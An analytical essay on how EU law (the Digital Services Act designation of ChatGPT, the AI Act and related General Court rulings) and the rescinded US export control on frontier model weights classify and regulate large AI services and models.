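One objection to treating ChatGPT as a search engine is that it writes answers, whereas a search engine finds and ranks other people's pages. The Act's definition of a search engine's active recipient refers to information "indexed and presented" by the service, and OpenAI says it partly relies on other companies' search technology. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that the definition of a search engine itself does not mention indexing. Google and Bing now also place AI-written summaries in their results, so a rule that excluded written answers would soon be hard to apply to the services the Act most obviously covers.

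A more technical objection is that a chatbot composes its own text, so it looks more like an author than an "intermediary". The Act recognises three kinds of intermediary service, which transmit other people's information, store it temporarily to speed up transmission, or host it. Lorente and Gardhouse answer that search engines are hosting services because they store users' queries. This is rather strained, since people submit a query to get an answer and hardly think about storage. However, Google Search has much the same problem and legislators plainly meant to cover it, so the difficulty lies more in untidy drafting than in a difference between Google and ChatGPT.

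Critics can also point to the cost of the duties. The Verfassungsblog article cites estimates of $150 million and €260 million a year for a single large platform and concedes that such costs might discourage new competitors. The threshold of 45 million users exempts most new competitors until they grow. High costs would be a reason to change the duties, but they do not affect whether ChatGPT meets the definition.

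The objections are much stronger when ChatGPT answers without searching the web. Recital 119 covers chatbots only "to the extent that" they perform searches. On the present wording, a chatbot with no access to the web would probably not be a search engine, however many people used it. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that answering this way also resembles search, because a trained model stores knowledge from across the internet and can retrieve it, but the model still does not search any websites when someone asks it a question.

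A chatbot's classification also depends on the service it is part of. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said that ChatGPT was like a search engine because it could direct people to a website, but that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is. Such a chatbot can come under the Act as part of the network. Two nearly identical chatbots could therefore fall into different categories, and a third, without web search or a host social network, could fall outside both.

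### Which functions the designation covers

The European Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web". It named ChatGPT as a whole, but the declared figure of 159.1 million users covers only the search feature. It is therefore somewhat unclear which parts of the product the extra duties apply to.

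Suppose a teenager asks ChatGPT how to lose weight quickly. If ChatGPT searches the web and summarises what it finds, the search engine designation clearly covers the answer, and OpenAI must assess the risk to minors and to their health. If ChatGPT answers without searching, OpenAI could argue that it was not acting as a search engine, though the teenager might not notice any difference. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure that 46% of ChatGPT queries use search, so a designation limited to those queries would leave out more than half.

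Vermeulen and Lemoine, who argued for designating ChatGPT three years earlier, observe that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messaging. On that precedent, ordinary chat would fall outside the designation. But Article 34(1) requires a designated company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they suggest that the chat function could be one of these. The Commission also announced that it would gain powers to investigate the functions behind the three services and, where applicable, any related system.

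The broader reading is more convincing for some risks than for others. If the same model writes both kinds of answer, a tendency to invent facts or give dangerous advice will affect both, and OpenAI could hardly assess the search answers properly without examining the model. The link is weaker for features like editing a user's own text. No court has ruled on the question, and OpenAI's first risk assessment may show how far the company thinks its duties extend.

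ChatGPT also resembles a platform in that users can adapt versions of it for particular tasks, called custom GPTs, and share them. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this makes ChatGPT a mixture of search engine and platform, and that OpenAI should assess the risks of both. The Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how many people use custom GPTs, so it is unclear whether they would reach the threshold for a platform.

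The same uncertainty could determine whether the Commission can name a smaller chatbot at all. If a chatbot has 60 million users but only 30 million of them ever trigger a web search, only the 30 million seem to count under the definition of an active recipient. The Commission's guide does count every visitor to a shopping site that sells its own goods alongside those of other traders, because anyone who comes for the site's own goods will also see the others. That reasoning does not easily extend to chatbots, since a person who asks for a poem sees no search results.

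A large gap between the two totals may be uncommon, because one search in a month is enough to make someone a user for that month. If 46% of queries triggered a search and these were spread evenly, a person who asked five questions would trigger at least one search about 95% of the time. Searches are not spread that evenly, but the share of regular users who use search in a given month is probably much higher than 46%.

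### Effects under other laws

Lawmakers can use the list to decide who must follow rules that have little to do with user numbers. The Digital Services Act does this for online marketplaces. Small companies that run one are normally exempt from checking their traders' identities, but they lose the exemption if the Commission designates the marketplace.

The most important example for AI is the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. National authorities enforce many of the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the finished products that companies build around models. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" to enforce those rules for AI systems that are designated very large services or are integrated into one. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's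 *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Because it depends on the designation, it presumably took effect for ChatGPT with the decision of 31 August, four months before the extra duties begin.

This changes fairly little for OpenAI. The amended Article 75 separately puts the AI Office in charge of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and that already covered ChatGPT. But unlike the rule for designated services, this one has exceptions, including for systems related to products under certain EU safety laws.

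Reddit and Roblox could notice a bigger difference. Suppose Roblox builds an assistant using another company's model. Before the designation, a national authority would have supervised the assistant under the AI Act, but now the AI Office does. If Roblox instead integrates an independent start-up's assistant, the AI Office apparently supervises the start-up, while Roblox, which only deploys the system, stays under the national authority. A company with few users of its own could therefore get a new supervisor because the Commission named one of its customers.

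The AI Office can demand information, enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, and seal premises during an inspection. It can also recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

The designation changes who enforces the AI Act but does not add to a system's obligations under it. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. For now, the AI Office's new role mainly concerns prohibited practices and transparency. The designation also does not put OpenAI's models in the AI Act's stricter tier, though the Commission could cite the published user count as evidence under Annex XIII if it had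 to decide whether to add one of them to that tier.

The preamble to the Digital Omnibus makes the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry" for examining these AI systems, which should spare companies some duplicate work. It also lets officials use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. OpenAI could disclose a problem in its risk assessment and then refuse to let the AI Office use that document in a case under the AI Act. The AI Office would have to request the evidence again under its own powers, even though it is part of the Commission.

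ChatGPT's new status has no automatic effect under the Digital Markets Act. The Act's list of core platform services includes search engines but not generative AI. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that gatekeeper status for OpenAI is therefore no longer far-fetched, though the company would have to meet a more demanding test. ChatGPT search first reported more than 45 million users in 2025, so even if 2025 counts, it could not meet the Act's three-year presumption before the end of 2027. The Commission would have to open a market investigation to act sooner, as it did for iPadOS.

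## Challenging a designation in court

The Commission names a service under the Digital Services Act in a decision addressed to the company, which then has two months and ten days to ask the EU's General Court to annul it. By October 2026 the court had dismissed three such challenges, brought by the fashion retailer Zalando, Amazon and the operator of the adult site Stripchat. These rulings give a fair idea of how judges would treat a designation under the AI Act, although all three concerned a user count and the AI Act often calls for a judgement.

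### Why a name makes it easier to sue

EU law lets a company challenge a decision addressed to it but makes it very hard to challenge legislation directly. The company would have to show that the law affects it individually, in a way that sets it apart from anyone else the law might cover. A company can almost never show this for a general threshold, because even if only five companies train models above 10^25 FLOP, another could start doing so the next year.

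A developer whose model is above the compute threshold may therefore have no decision to challenge. It could ignore the stricter duties and contest any resulting fine, but few companies would risk that. It could also try to rebut the presumption and sue if the Commission rejects its case, but it might have no honest argument that its model is unremarkable. A challenge to the model's entry on the public list may fail too, because EU judges annul only acts that change someone's legal position, and the entry merely records a status the model already has. National courts can refer doubts about a law's validity to the Court of Justice, but the Commission enforces these rules itself, so a suitable national case may never arise.

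If the Commission names a developer that is below the threshold, that developer is in a better position to go to court. The Commission's decision imposes the duties in practice, so the developer can challenge it at once.

A company challenging its designation can also contest the general rule behind it, as the General Court (2025) confirmed in Amazon's case. The Commission accepted that Amazon could in principle contest the threshold of 45 million users, but argued that Amazon was really challenging the duties of designated platforms, which had no direct legal connection with the decision. The court rejected this argument because the decision applied the threshold, so if the threshold were unlawful, the decision would be invalid too.

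People who want the Commission to name a service or model have no comparable route, because a consumer group or a rival would struggle to show that a refusal concerned it individually. Such groups can support the Commission once somebody else has sued, as the consumer organisation BEUC did against Amazon. The free-speech group Article 19 did the same in the Stripchat case, according to InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026). The courts are therefore much better placed to correct an excessive designation than a failure to designate.

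### Zalando and the 83 million visitors

Zalando sells its own stock and lets other companies sell on its site through its Partner Programme. The Commission designated the site on 25 April 2023 because it had more than 83 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando sued in Case T-348/23. It argued that only people exposed to the outside sellers' information should count, and put their number at about 30 million.

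The General Court dismissed Zalando's action on 3 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), the court agreed with part of Zalando's reasoning. It held that the site is an online platform only to the extent that outside sellers market goods on it, because Zalando publishes its own information in its own sales. Zalando checks and sometimes rewrites the outside sellers' descriptions, but the court held that the information still comes at least partly from the sellers.

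Zalando lost its argument about how its users were counted. Seeing a product's name, description or photograph is enough to expose a person to a seller's information. When Zalando and an outside seller offered the same item, the site used one page for both, and shoppers learned who was selling it only after choosing, for example, a size. Zalando could not identify which of its users had seen outside sellers' information, so the court allowed the Commission to treat all of them as having seen it.

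Zalando based its figure of 30 million on the value of sales under the Partner Programme. This is a poor measure of exposure, since a shopper who looks at five partners' jackets and then buys Zalando's own adds nothing to the partners' sales. Zalando would have fallen below the threshold only if more than 38 million people, or about 46% of all users, had gone a month without seeing any partner's offer. That seems unlikely given the shared product pages, so the outcome was probably right on the facts.

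The court's reasoning is more debatable. According to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026), Zalando says in its appeal that the court reversed the burden of proof. The Act requires the Commission to designate platforms with 45 million users, which suggests that the Commission must establish the number. But Zalando designed the pages and held the data. If missing records counted in a company's favour, companies could most easily avoid designation by keeping no records.

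The same reasoning could matter for chatbots. A company with 60 million users, of whom 30 million trigger a web search, can stay off the list if its search logs prove the lower figure. If it cannot tell which users triggered a search, the Commission could cite Zalando and count all 60 million.

Zalando also argued that the Act's rules, including the concept of an active user, breached the principles of legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality, according to eucrim's *Case T-348/23*. Its chief executive, Robert Gentz, had complained that the Commission designated Zalando "on the basis of visitors" but other companies on the basis of users, Pinsent Masons reported.

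The court rejected these arguments too. It emphasised that a marketplace with 45 million users can help sellers market dangerous or illegal products to a significant part of the EU's population. Gentz's complaint was not very strong, because people who only look count as users of every online platform, including social networks.

### Amazon's attack on the threshold

In Case T-367/23, Amazon argued that legislators should not have applied the threshold of 45 million users to online shops. It did not dispute that its store exceeded that threshold. The General Court dismissed the action on 19 November 2025.

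One of Amazon's arguments was that shops cannot create "systemic" risk because they do not depend on each other, whereas banks are connected and the failure of one can spread to others. The court replied that the Act uses the word to mean risks to society as a whole that could affect a large part of the population, and that a single independent platform can create those.

Amazon also said that its site posed little risk to elections, public health or children. The judges pointed to its own advertising rules, which banned political campaigning, religious advocacy and pictures of children cycling without helmets. Amazon would have had little need for these rules if nobody could use a marketplace to spread such material. Even if Amazon had policed its site well in the past, that did not rule out future harm.

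The standard of review made the case very hard to win. When legislators make political, economic and social choices that require complex assessments, EU judges give them broad discretion and intervene only if a measure is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. A company therefore does not win merely by showing that a less burdensome rule was available.

Amazon argued that legislators could instead have used qualitative criteria, as EU telecommunications law does, or a presumption that companies can rebut, as in the Digital Markets Act. It added that the extra work would have been manageable because so few platforms were involved. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria when it drafted the law, but thought that deciding case by case could create legal uncertainty and make designation slower and more expensive. Amazon did not dispute the delay or the expense, and the court relied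 on those two points. The court did not say whether qualitative criteria would also have been too uncertain.

The judges agreed with Amazon that the duties interfere with several of its fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business. They found that the duty to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling users restricts its freedom of expression, and that the duty to disclose advertising data interferes with the right to private life, which also protects companies' confidential information. They found no interference with the right to property, because administrative burdens do not take the platform away from its owner.

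The court then held that consumer protection justified each interference. For private life it used a stricter test, which allows only strictly necessary interference. Amazon still failed, partly because advertising brought in only 7% of its revenue and much of the information was already public. Amazon also gave no estimate of what changing its computer systems would cost.

The court rejected Amazon's equal-treatment arguments because of the same discretion. Amazon claimed that illegal goods were more common on small marketplaces, and that a platform used by much of one country's population could escape the rules by staying below 45 million users. The court thought that larger platforms were still more likely to create risks across the EU, so the distinction was not arbitrary. It also accepted that the rules could leave out ordinary online retailers, because they mainly publish their own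 information, while a marketplace may unknowingly spread illegal content from its sellers.

### The supervisory fees

Meta and TikTok won their cases in September 2025 with a narrower argument about legal form. Designated services pay the Commission an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them, and the amount depends on each service's average monthly users. On 27 November 2023 the Commission set the first fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Meta challenged its fees in Case T-55/24, and TikTok challenged its fee in Case T-58/24 (De la Vega, 2025, *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*).

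The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the individual fee decisions. The court called the method "an essential and indispensable element" of the fee, as Law Society Gazette's *EU court annuls decision on DSA fees* reports, and held that it belonged in a delegated act. The Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but not a decision that sets one company's fee.

On 10 September 2025 the General Court (2025) annulled TikTok's fee decision and Meta's, but kept the effects of both in place for up to 12 months while the Commission adopted the method properly. The Commission did not have to repay the 2023 fees in the meantime, and a spokesperson said the ruling required "a purely formal correction", according to PYMNTS.

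The rulings came a week after Zalando's defeat and did not undermine it. Article 33 allows but does not require the Commission to set a counting method for designations by delegated act. Small differences in method also rarely affect a designation, which requires only that the number be at least 45 million, but they matter much more for a fee that rises and falls with the number.

### Appeals, and the duties in the meantime

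Zalando appealed its defeat to the Court of Justice on 13 November 2025 (Case C-724/25 P). Amazon has also appealed its defeat (C-40/26 P), and the Commission has filed a cross-appeal (C-47/26 P). Both companies' appeals were still pending on 18 October 2026, according to *Digital Services Act: summary and links* by the law professor Steve Peers (2026). Such appeals can raise only questions of law, so Zalando can contest whether the Commission was entitled to presume exposure but cannot ask for a new count.

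*Il Tribunale UE conferma* (Baldari, 2026) reports the newest ruling, in which the General Court dismissed an action by Stripchat's operator, Technius, on 14 October 2026 (Case T-134/24). Technius had argued that the designation breached legal certainty and equal treatment, and that the Commission gave inadequate reasons and did not hear it properly. Although the Commission had already withdrawn the designation, the court held that Technius still had an interest in a ruling, presumably because the designation had imposed duties while it lasted. That holding is useful for AI developers, whose models may well be obsolete before a court rules.

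Zalando waited a little over 28 months from designation to judgment, and Amazon almost 31. ByteDance's challenge under the Digital Markets Act took only about ten months, so a faster ruling is possible. A company must comply while it waits unless a judge suspends the duties. Amazon obtained a temporary order in September 2023 that delayed publication of its advertising data, but the Court of Justice overturned it in March 2024. Peers reports that judges also refused similar requests from adult sites.

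### Arguments that would probably fail under the AI Act

Judges would be unlikely to strike down the 10^25 threshold just because compute is a rough measure of danger. A developer could bring better evidence than Amazon did, including Hooker's criticism that the number has no clear scientific basis. But the developer would have to show that the legislators' choice was manifestly inappropriate, and the AI Act already contains much of what Amazon wanted, including a presumption that companies can rebut.

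A developer at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would also have little success arguing that it is unfair for a competitor just below the threshold, at 9.9 × 10^24, to have a better model and fewer duties. Any numerical threshold produces such cases, and the Commission can designate the competitor's model individually.

A good safety record should not defeat a designation either, since Amazon's careful policing did not help its case. This supports the Commission's view that safeguards do not take a model out of the stricter tier.

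Poor records could hurt a developer as they hurt Zalando. If a company used the same chips to generate private synthetic data and to do exploratory research, and cannot separate the two, the Commission could plausibly count all of that compute towards the total. The argument is weaker for counting an open model's users, because the developer of a freely downloadable model has no total to start from. Zalando had a total of 83 million visitors, from which it failed to subtract anyone.

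### Arguments that remain open

The broad discretion in Amazon's case belonged to the legislators who chose the threshold. When the Commission names a model under Annex XIII, it makes its own assessment of the evidence. EU courts also allow the Commission some discretion in technical matters, but they review its assessments more closely. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice required judges to check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it covers everything relevant and whether it can support the conclusion. Meta won its case about Marketplace in June 2026 on similar grounds, because the Commission had failed to analyse relevant facts.

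A developer could therefore dispute the benchmarks, the reference model and how officials ran the tests. The start-up with a 6 × 10^24 FLOP model, for example, would have a strong case if the Commission had compared its model only with GPT-4o. Its case would be much weaker if several recent tests supported the designation and the Commission had explained its choice of tests. Judges are unlikely to redo a competent evaluation just because another method would have produced a lower score.

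The duty to give reasons should also matter more here than for designations based on user numbers, which can be justified in a few lines because one number decides the matter. When the Commission applies seven unweighted criteria, a developer needs to know which ones it relied on and why they outweighed the rest. To respond before the decision, the developer also needs the test results and probably the prompts and software tools used to produce them. Officials may want to keep some of this secret, particularly for tests of dangerous abilities. Technius lost its arguments on both the duty to give reasons and the right to be heard, but its case offers little guidance on how much the Commission must disclose when the evidence is an experiment.

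Equal treatment is a more serious argument when the Commission chooses whom to name, because under Annex XIII it could name one model and not a very similar one. The developer would need to show that the models are closely comparable. Meta's comparison of Messenger with Gmail, based on user numbers alone, failed. Even with a close comparison, the fact that officials wrongly spared one company does not normally exempt another from the rule. The comparison would be more useful as evidence that the Commission had misapplied its own criteria.

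A developer could also base an argument on the fee judgments. The AI Act provides for delegated acts to update the compute threshold, supplement the benchmarks and specify the Annex XIII criteria. If the AI Office adopted a general scoring formula like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, and merely attached it to a designation decision, the developer could object that an essential element had again bypassed the Parliament and the Council. It could raise the same objection to the rules for counting training compute, which the Commission set out in guidelines. This would matter most for a model close to the 10^25 threshold, where the result depends on whether synthetic data is counted.

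The Commission can reasonably answer that a designation under Annex XIII is an overall assessment of one model, and that officials can use a test score as evidence without turning it into a general method. The Commission's compute guidelines are not binding, so a court could interpret the Act for itself. The challenge would be stronger if the Commission applied a fixed cutoff score to every model.

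Arguing that Annex XIII itself is too vague looks less promising. A developer could quote the Commission's warning that qualitative criteria may create legal uncertainty, but other EU laws use such criteria, and the judges in Amazon's case did not suggest they were unlawful.

Cost might be a better argument for a small developer. The court noted that very large platforms are likely to have extensive resources, but a start-up with an unusually efficient model may not. Such a company could argue that giving it no time to prepare for the duties was disproportionate, especially if it had detailed figures for what they would cost. A transition period in the designation decision would largely avoid this dispute.

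If a developer won, the court could annul the designation but would not decide whether the model belongs in the stricter tier. The Commission could then run better tests and designate the model again. After a case as long as Zalando's, the Commission would probably have more reason to examine the developer's newer models.

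## The rescinded US control on frontier model weights

Nobody ever had to comply with the US control on model weights, unlike the EU designations, which applied even while companies challenged them in court. The US government announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, that it would not enforce the control. The control was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued a week before President Biden left office by the Bureau of Industry and Security, a US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. Most of the framework concerns advanced computer chips.

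### Which weights needed a licence

The framework created export classification number 4E091 (4 for computers, E for technology). It covered the weights of closed models (those whose weights are unpublished) trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This was ten times the EU's threshold. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that later training, such as fine-tuning, counted towards the total. A closed model that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 for fine-tuning would therefore have been covered.

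The licence requirement covered exports to every other country, including close allies. According to the text in AGORA, it also covered weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US export rules, so a French developer could have needed US permission to export a model it had trained in France.

The US rule exempted published weights regardless of how much computation was used to train them. The Bureau described this as its general practice, since US export rules do not normally restrict information that anyone can obtain. A developer that could not get a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil could therefore still have published them worldwide. The AI Act, by contrast, keeps open models in its stricter tier.

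### A threshold that moved with open models

A note to 4E091 tied the threshold to the best published model. A closed model was exempt if its training had taken fewer operations than a developer would need to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. The comparison used "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". In effect:

threshold = the larger of 10^26 and N

where N is the number of operations needed to match the best published model.

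If somebody had published a model so good that matching it took 3 × 10^26 training operations, closed models trained with less than that would no longer have needed a licence. The publisher could have been in any country, so a Chinese laboratory could have loosened the US control by releasing a strong enough model. This is reasonable, because there is little point in stopping a foreign company from obtaining a closed model if it can download a better one for free.

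Unlike the EU's figure, this threshold could rise without any official deciding to raise it. But N is an estimate that depends on how efficiently developers can train. As methods improve, matching the same published model takes fewer operations, so N could fall as well as rise, though the threshold could never drop below 10^26.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the note compares models by operations rather than ability. A company that wasted a lot of computation could therefore have needed a licence for a model weaker than the best open one.

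The control had a separate allowance for companies that started from an open model, trained it further and kept the result private. According to National Law Review, the limit was the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25% of the training compute of the most advanced open model. If that model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations, a company could have added up to 5 × 10^25.

According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, developers could work out for themselves whether 4E091 applied or ask the Bureau to confirm it. The framework did not provide for a public list of controlled models or, unlike the AI Act, a power to name a model below the threshold. A closed model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would have been exempt even if unusually efficient training had made it the best in the world.

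### Countries, data centres and listed parties

The framework named 18 favoured countries besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The Bureau chose places whose governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and where firms were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. The list included only ten of the EU's 27 members, leaving out countries such as Poland, Austria and Portugal.

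Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), including China, were at the other extreme. Most of the world fell between these two groups.

A second list named *validated end users*, companies that the Bureau had individually approved to receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The framework had two types of approval for data centres. A company from a favoured country could apply for universal status, which covered sites in most of the world, while a company from elsewhere needed national status for each country where it wanted to operate. Applicants had to describe their security plans and show that they had no ties to the armed forces or intelligence services of an embargoed country. Applicants for national status normally also had to disclose their customers. The Bureau could revoke an approval if the company broke its conditions.

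The *Entity List* is older and works in the opposite direction. A 2018 statute lets the government list foreign parties that it considers a threat to US national security or foreign policy, and restrict exports to them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). Exporters need a licence to send the specified items to a listed party, and the usual exceptions are generally unavailable.

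All three kinds of listing are constitutive, but companies want validated status or a home in a favoured country, whereas a company on the Entity List wants to get off it. Delay by the Bureau therefore keeps a data centre applicant waiting for approval, but can let exports continue to a dangerous buyer that the Bureau has not yet added to the Entity List.

### The same weights, three recipients

Suppose an American developer has trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and no published model comes close to it. Three companies ask for a copy of the weights.

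The first is a German manufacturer with a German parent company. The developer could have sent it the weights without a licence, under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. This exception required recipients of chips to be located in a favoured country, but for weights the recipient's headquarters mattered more than its location. The manufacturer could therefore also have kept a copy at its own site in Brazil, but not at one in China.

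The exception's security conditions were due to apply from 15 January 2026. The data centre needed outside certification each year and either guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time, and the area around the servers could not have windows. The weights had to stay on machines that no other organisation used. The company also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If somebody could extract all the weights through a connection within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface.

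The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. Spread over six months, or about 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, that is roughly 127 kilobytes a second. Ordinary office internet connections are much faster, so the condition would have ruled out most general-purpose access to the machines holding the weights.

The second recipient is a Brazilian data-centre operator with national validated status. The allowance for each approved company started at 633 million points of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure of chip power, and rose to about 5.1 billion by 2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) equated a doubled national allowance, 1.58 billion points, with 100,000 of the best chips of the time. On that scale, approval would have let the operator acquire about 40,000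 chips at first and a total of about 320,000 by 2027.

But the Brazilian company could not have kept its own copy of the weights. Validated users could store covered weights only in favoured countries or at secure sites that a company from a favoured country owned or operated. The developer could have applied for an ordinary licence to send the weights to the Brazilian company, but the Bureau would have started from a presumption of denial. The Brazilian company also could not have trained a covered model from scratch in Brazil without permission, though it could have fine-tuned one using up to 25% of the original training compute.

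The control restricted who could hold the weights but hardly affected who could use the model. Brazilian customers could still have used it through an API, because the framework did not restrict API access and the developer could have answered their requests from its own servers. The developer could also have put the weights in a secure data centre that it ran itself in Brazil.

The third recipient is a party on the Entity List. The listing would have mattered a great deal if the company were based in Germany, because it would have overridden the exception for favoured countries, but it would have changed little if the company were based in Brazil, where the Bureau's default was already to refuse a licence. In either country, the company could have downloaded any published model, because the Entity List restricts only items covered by US export rules, and those rules don't cover published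 models.

The general threshold was the main control outside the favoured countries, while the Entity List covered individual companies inside them. Together they were fairly thorough on paper. Their weak point was that a listed company could ask for the weights through an unlisted subsidiary.

### The case for controlling weights

The Bureau's main worry was that hostile governments or other malicious actors could use advanced models to develop weapons, attack computer networks or carry out mass surveillance. It considered the weights especially worth protecting because training them is the expensive part of building a model. Model designs are often public or fairly easy to copy, but training needs large amounts of data and chips, and anyone who steals the weights avoids that expense.

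Weights are also harder to recover than chips. The Bureau cited public reporting that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips. It thought the risk was even greater for weights, which a thief can copy any number of times and send anywhere instantly.

This is a good argument for a rule that applies before the weights leave a secure site. It also explains why the Bureau wanted to require licences even for transfers to allies. The Bureau saw some risk of theft in every destination, and a worldwide requirement let it attach security conditions to low-risk transfers too.

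The Bureau also hoped that slower diffusion would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread. The moving threshold limited this benefit, because the control on a closed model ended once an equally capable model had been published, whether or not anyone had developed the safeguards.

### Objections from industry, allies and researchers

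Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, opposed the framework when the Bureau announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The Bureau later called the framework "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would hold back American innovation, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports.

The complaint about complexity had some basis even for a single transfer of weights. An exporter had to know the model's training compute, how the best published model compared, where the recipient and its ultimate parent were headquartered, where the recipient would store the weights, how secure that site was, and whether anyone involved was on the Entity List. If a customer from outside the favoured countries wanted to train a covered model on a cloud company's machines, the company was expected to ask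 whether the customer planned to export the result.

Critics who said the framework would hold back innovation were objecting mainly to the chip rules, which capped sales to much of the world. The weights control would have applied only to the few companies with closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those companies mostly sell access to their models rather than copies, and the framework did not restrict API access. The control would mainly have hurt organisations outside the favoured countries that wanted to run the best closed models on their own machines, for example to keep sensitive data under their own control.

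Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions protests from US partners and allies. The country list gave them grounds to object, because it would have let the US decide which EU companies could share technology with each other. A French developer that had trained a covered model on advanced American-designed chips could have sent the weights to a German company under the exception. To send them to a Polish company, it would have needed a US licence that the Bureau expected to refuse, although France and Poland share a single market.

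Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The framework's chokepoint for weights came before publication and applied only to developers who did not want to publish. Such a control covers very little if open models stay close to the best closed ones, and is more useful when the gap is wide.

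In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech under the US Constitution, but thinks any licensing system should protect speech anyway. The framework avoided the hardest version of this problem because it let developers publish weights. A future control that required permission to publish them would be much more open to a constitutional challenge.

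### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

The Commerce Department's press release of 13 May 2025 did not repeal the framework. The web version said the department had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF, dated a day earlier, said it had "initiated" one. The department later explained that it had only begun the process and that the framework would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US rules, until the process was complete.

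The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reviewed the press release after receiving a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action. It found that the decision not to enforce the framework was final and counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect.

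The Commerce Department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed because the policy applied to everyone and suspended the licensing duties in practice. GAO seems right, because a promise never to pursue any exporter goes beyond using discretion in a single case and changes the rule for all exporters.

The regulation required a licence for covered weights, but the authority that issued licences had said it would not enforce the requirement. Pillsbury, a law firm, warned that the time limit for enforcing export violations is five years, so a company that exported covered weights without a licence in June 2026 could in theory face a case until June 2031. Its reliance on the press release would probably be a strong defence, but it would still be less secure than if no licence had been required.

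The replacement took longer than the department had suggested. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the Bureau sent a draft rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later. The government's published agenda had described a plan to rescind "portions" of the framework and adopt a more streamlined one.

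The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the control in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster confirms that the repeal removed 4E091 along with most of the framework. The repeal left in place an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the rule on foreign-made chips.

The episode shows how easily a control can be undone when one agency created it by regulation. The Commission could hardly abandon the AI Act's 10^25 threshold by press release, because changing it requires a delegated act. The US approach makes a bad rule easier to correct, but it gives developers and foreign governments less reason to invest in compliance.

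### Chips and weights in December 2026

The November rule regulates access to computing power. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the exporter knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million points of processing performance, counted across linked data centres. On the White House's scale, that is about 760 chips. These chips would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations if each ran at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second.

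This closes a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could rent them in another country. The Bureau had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

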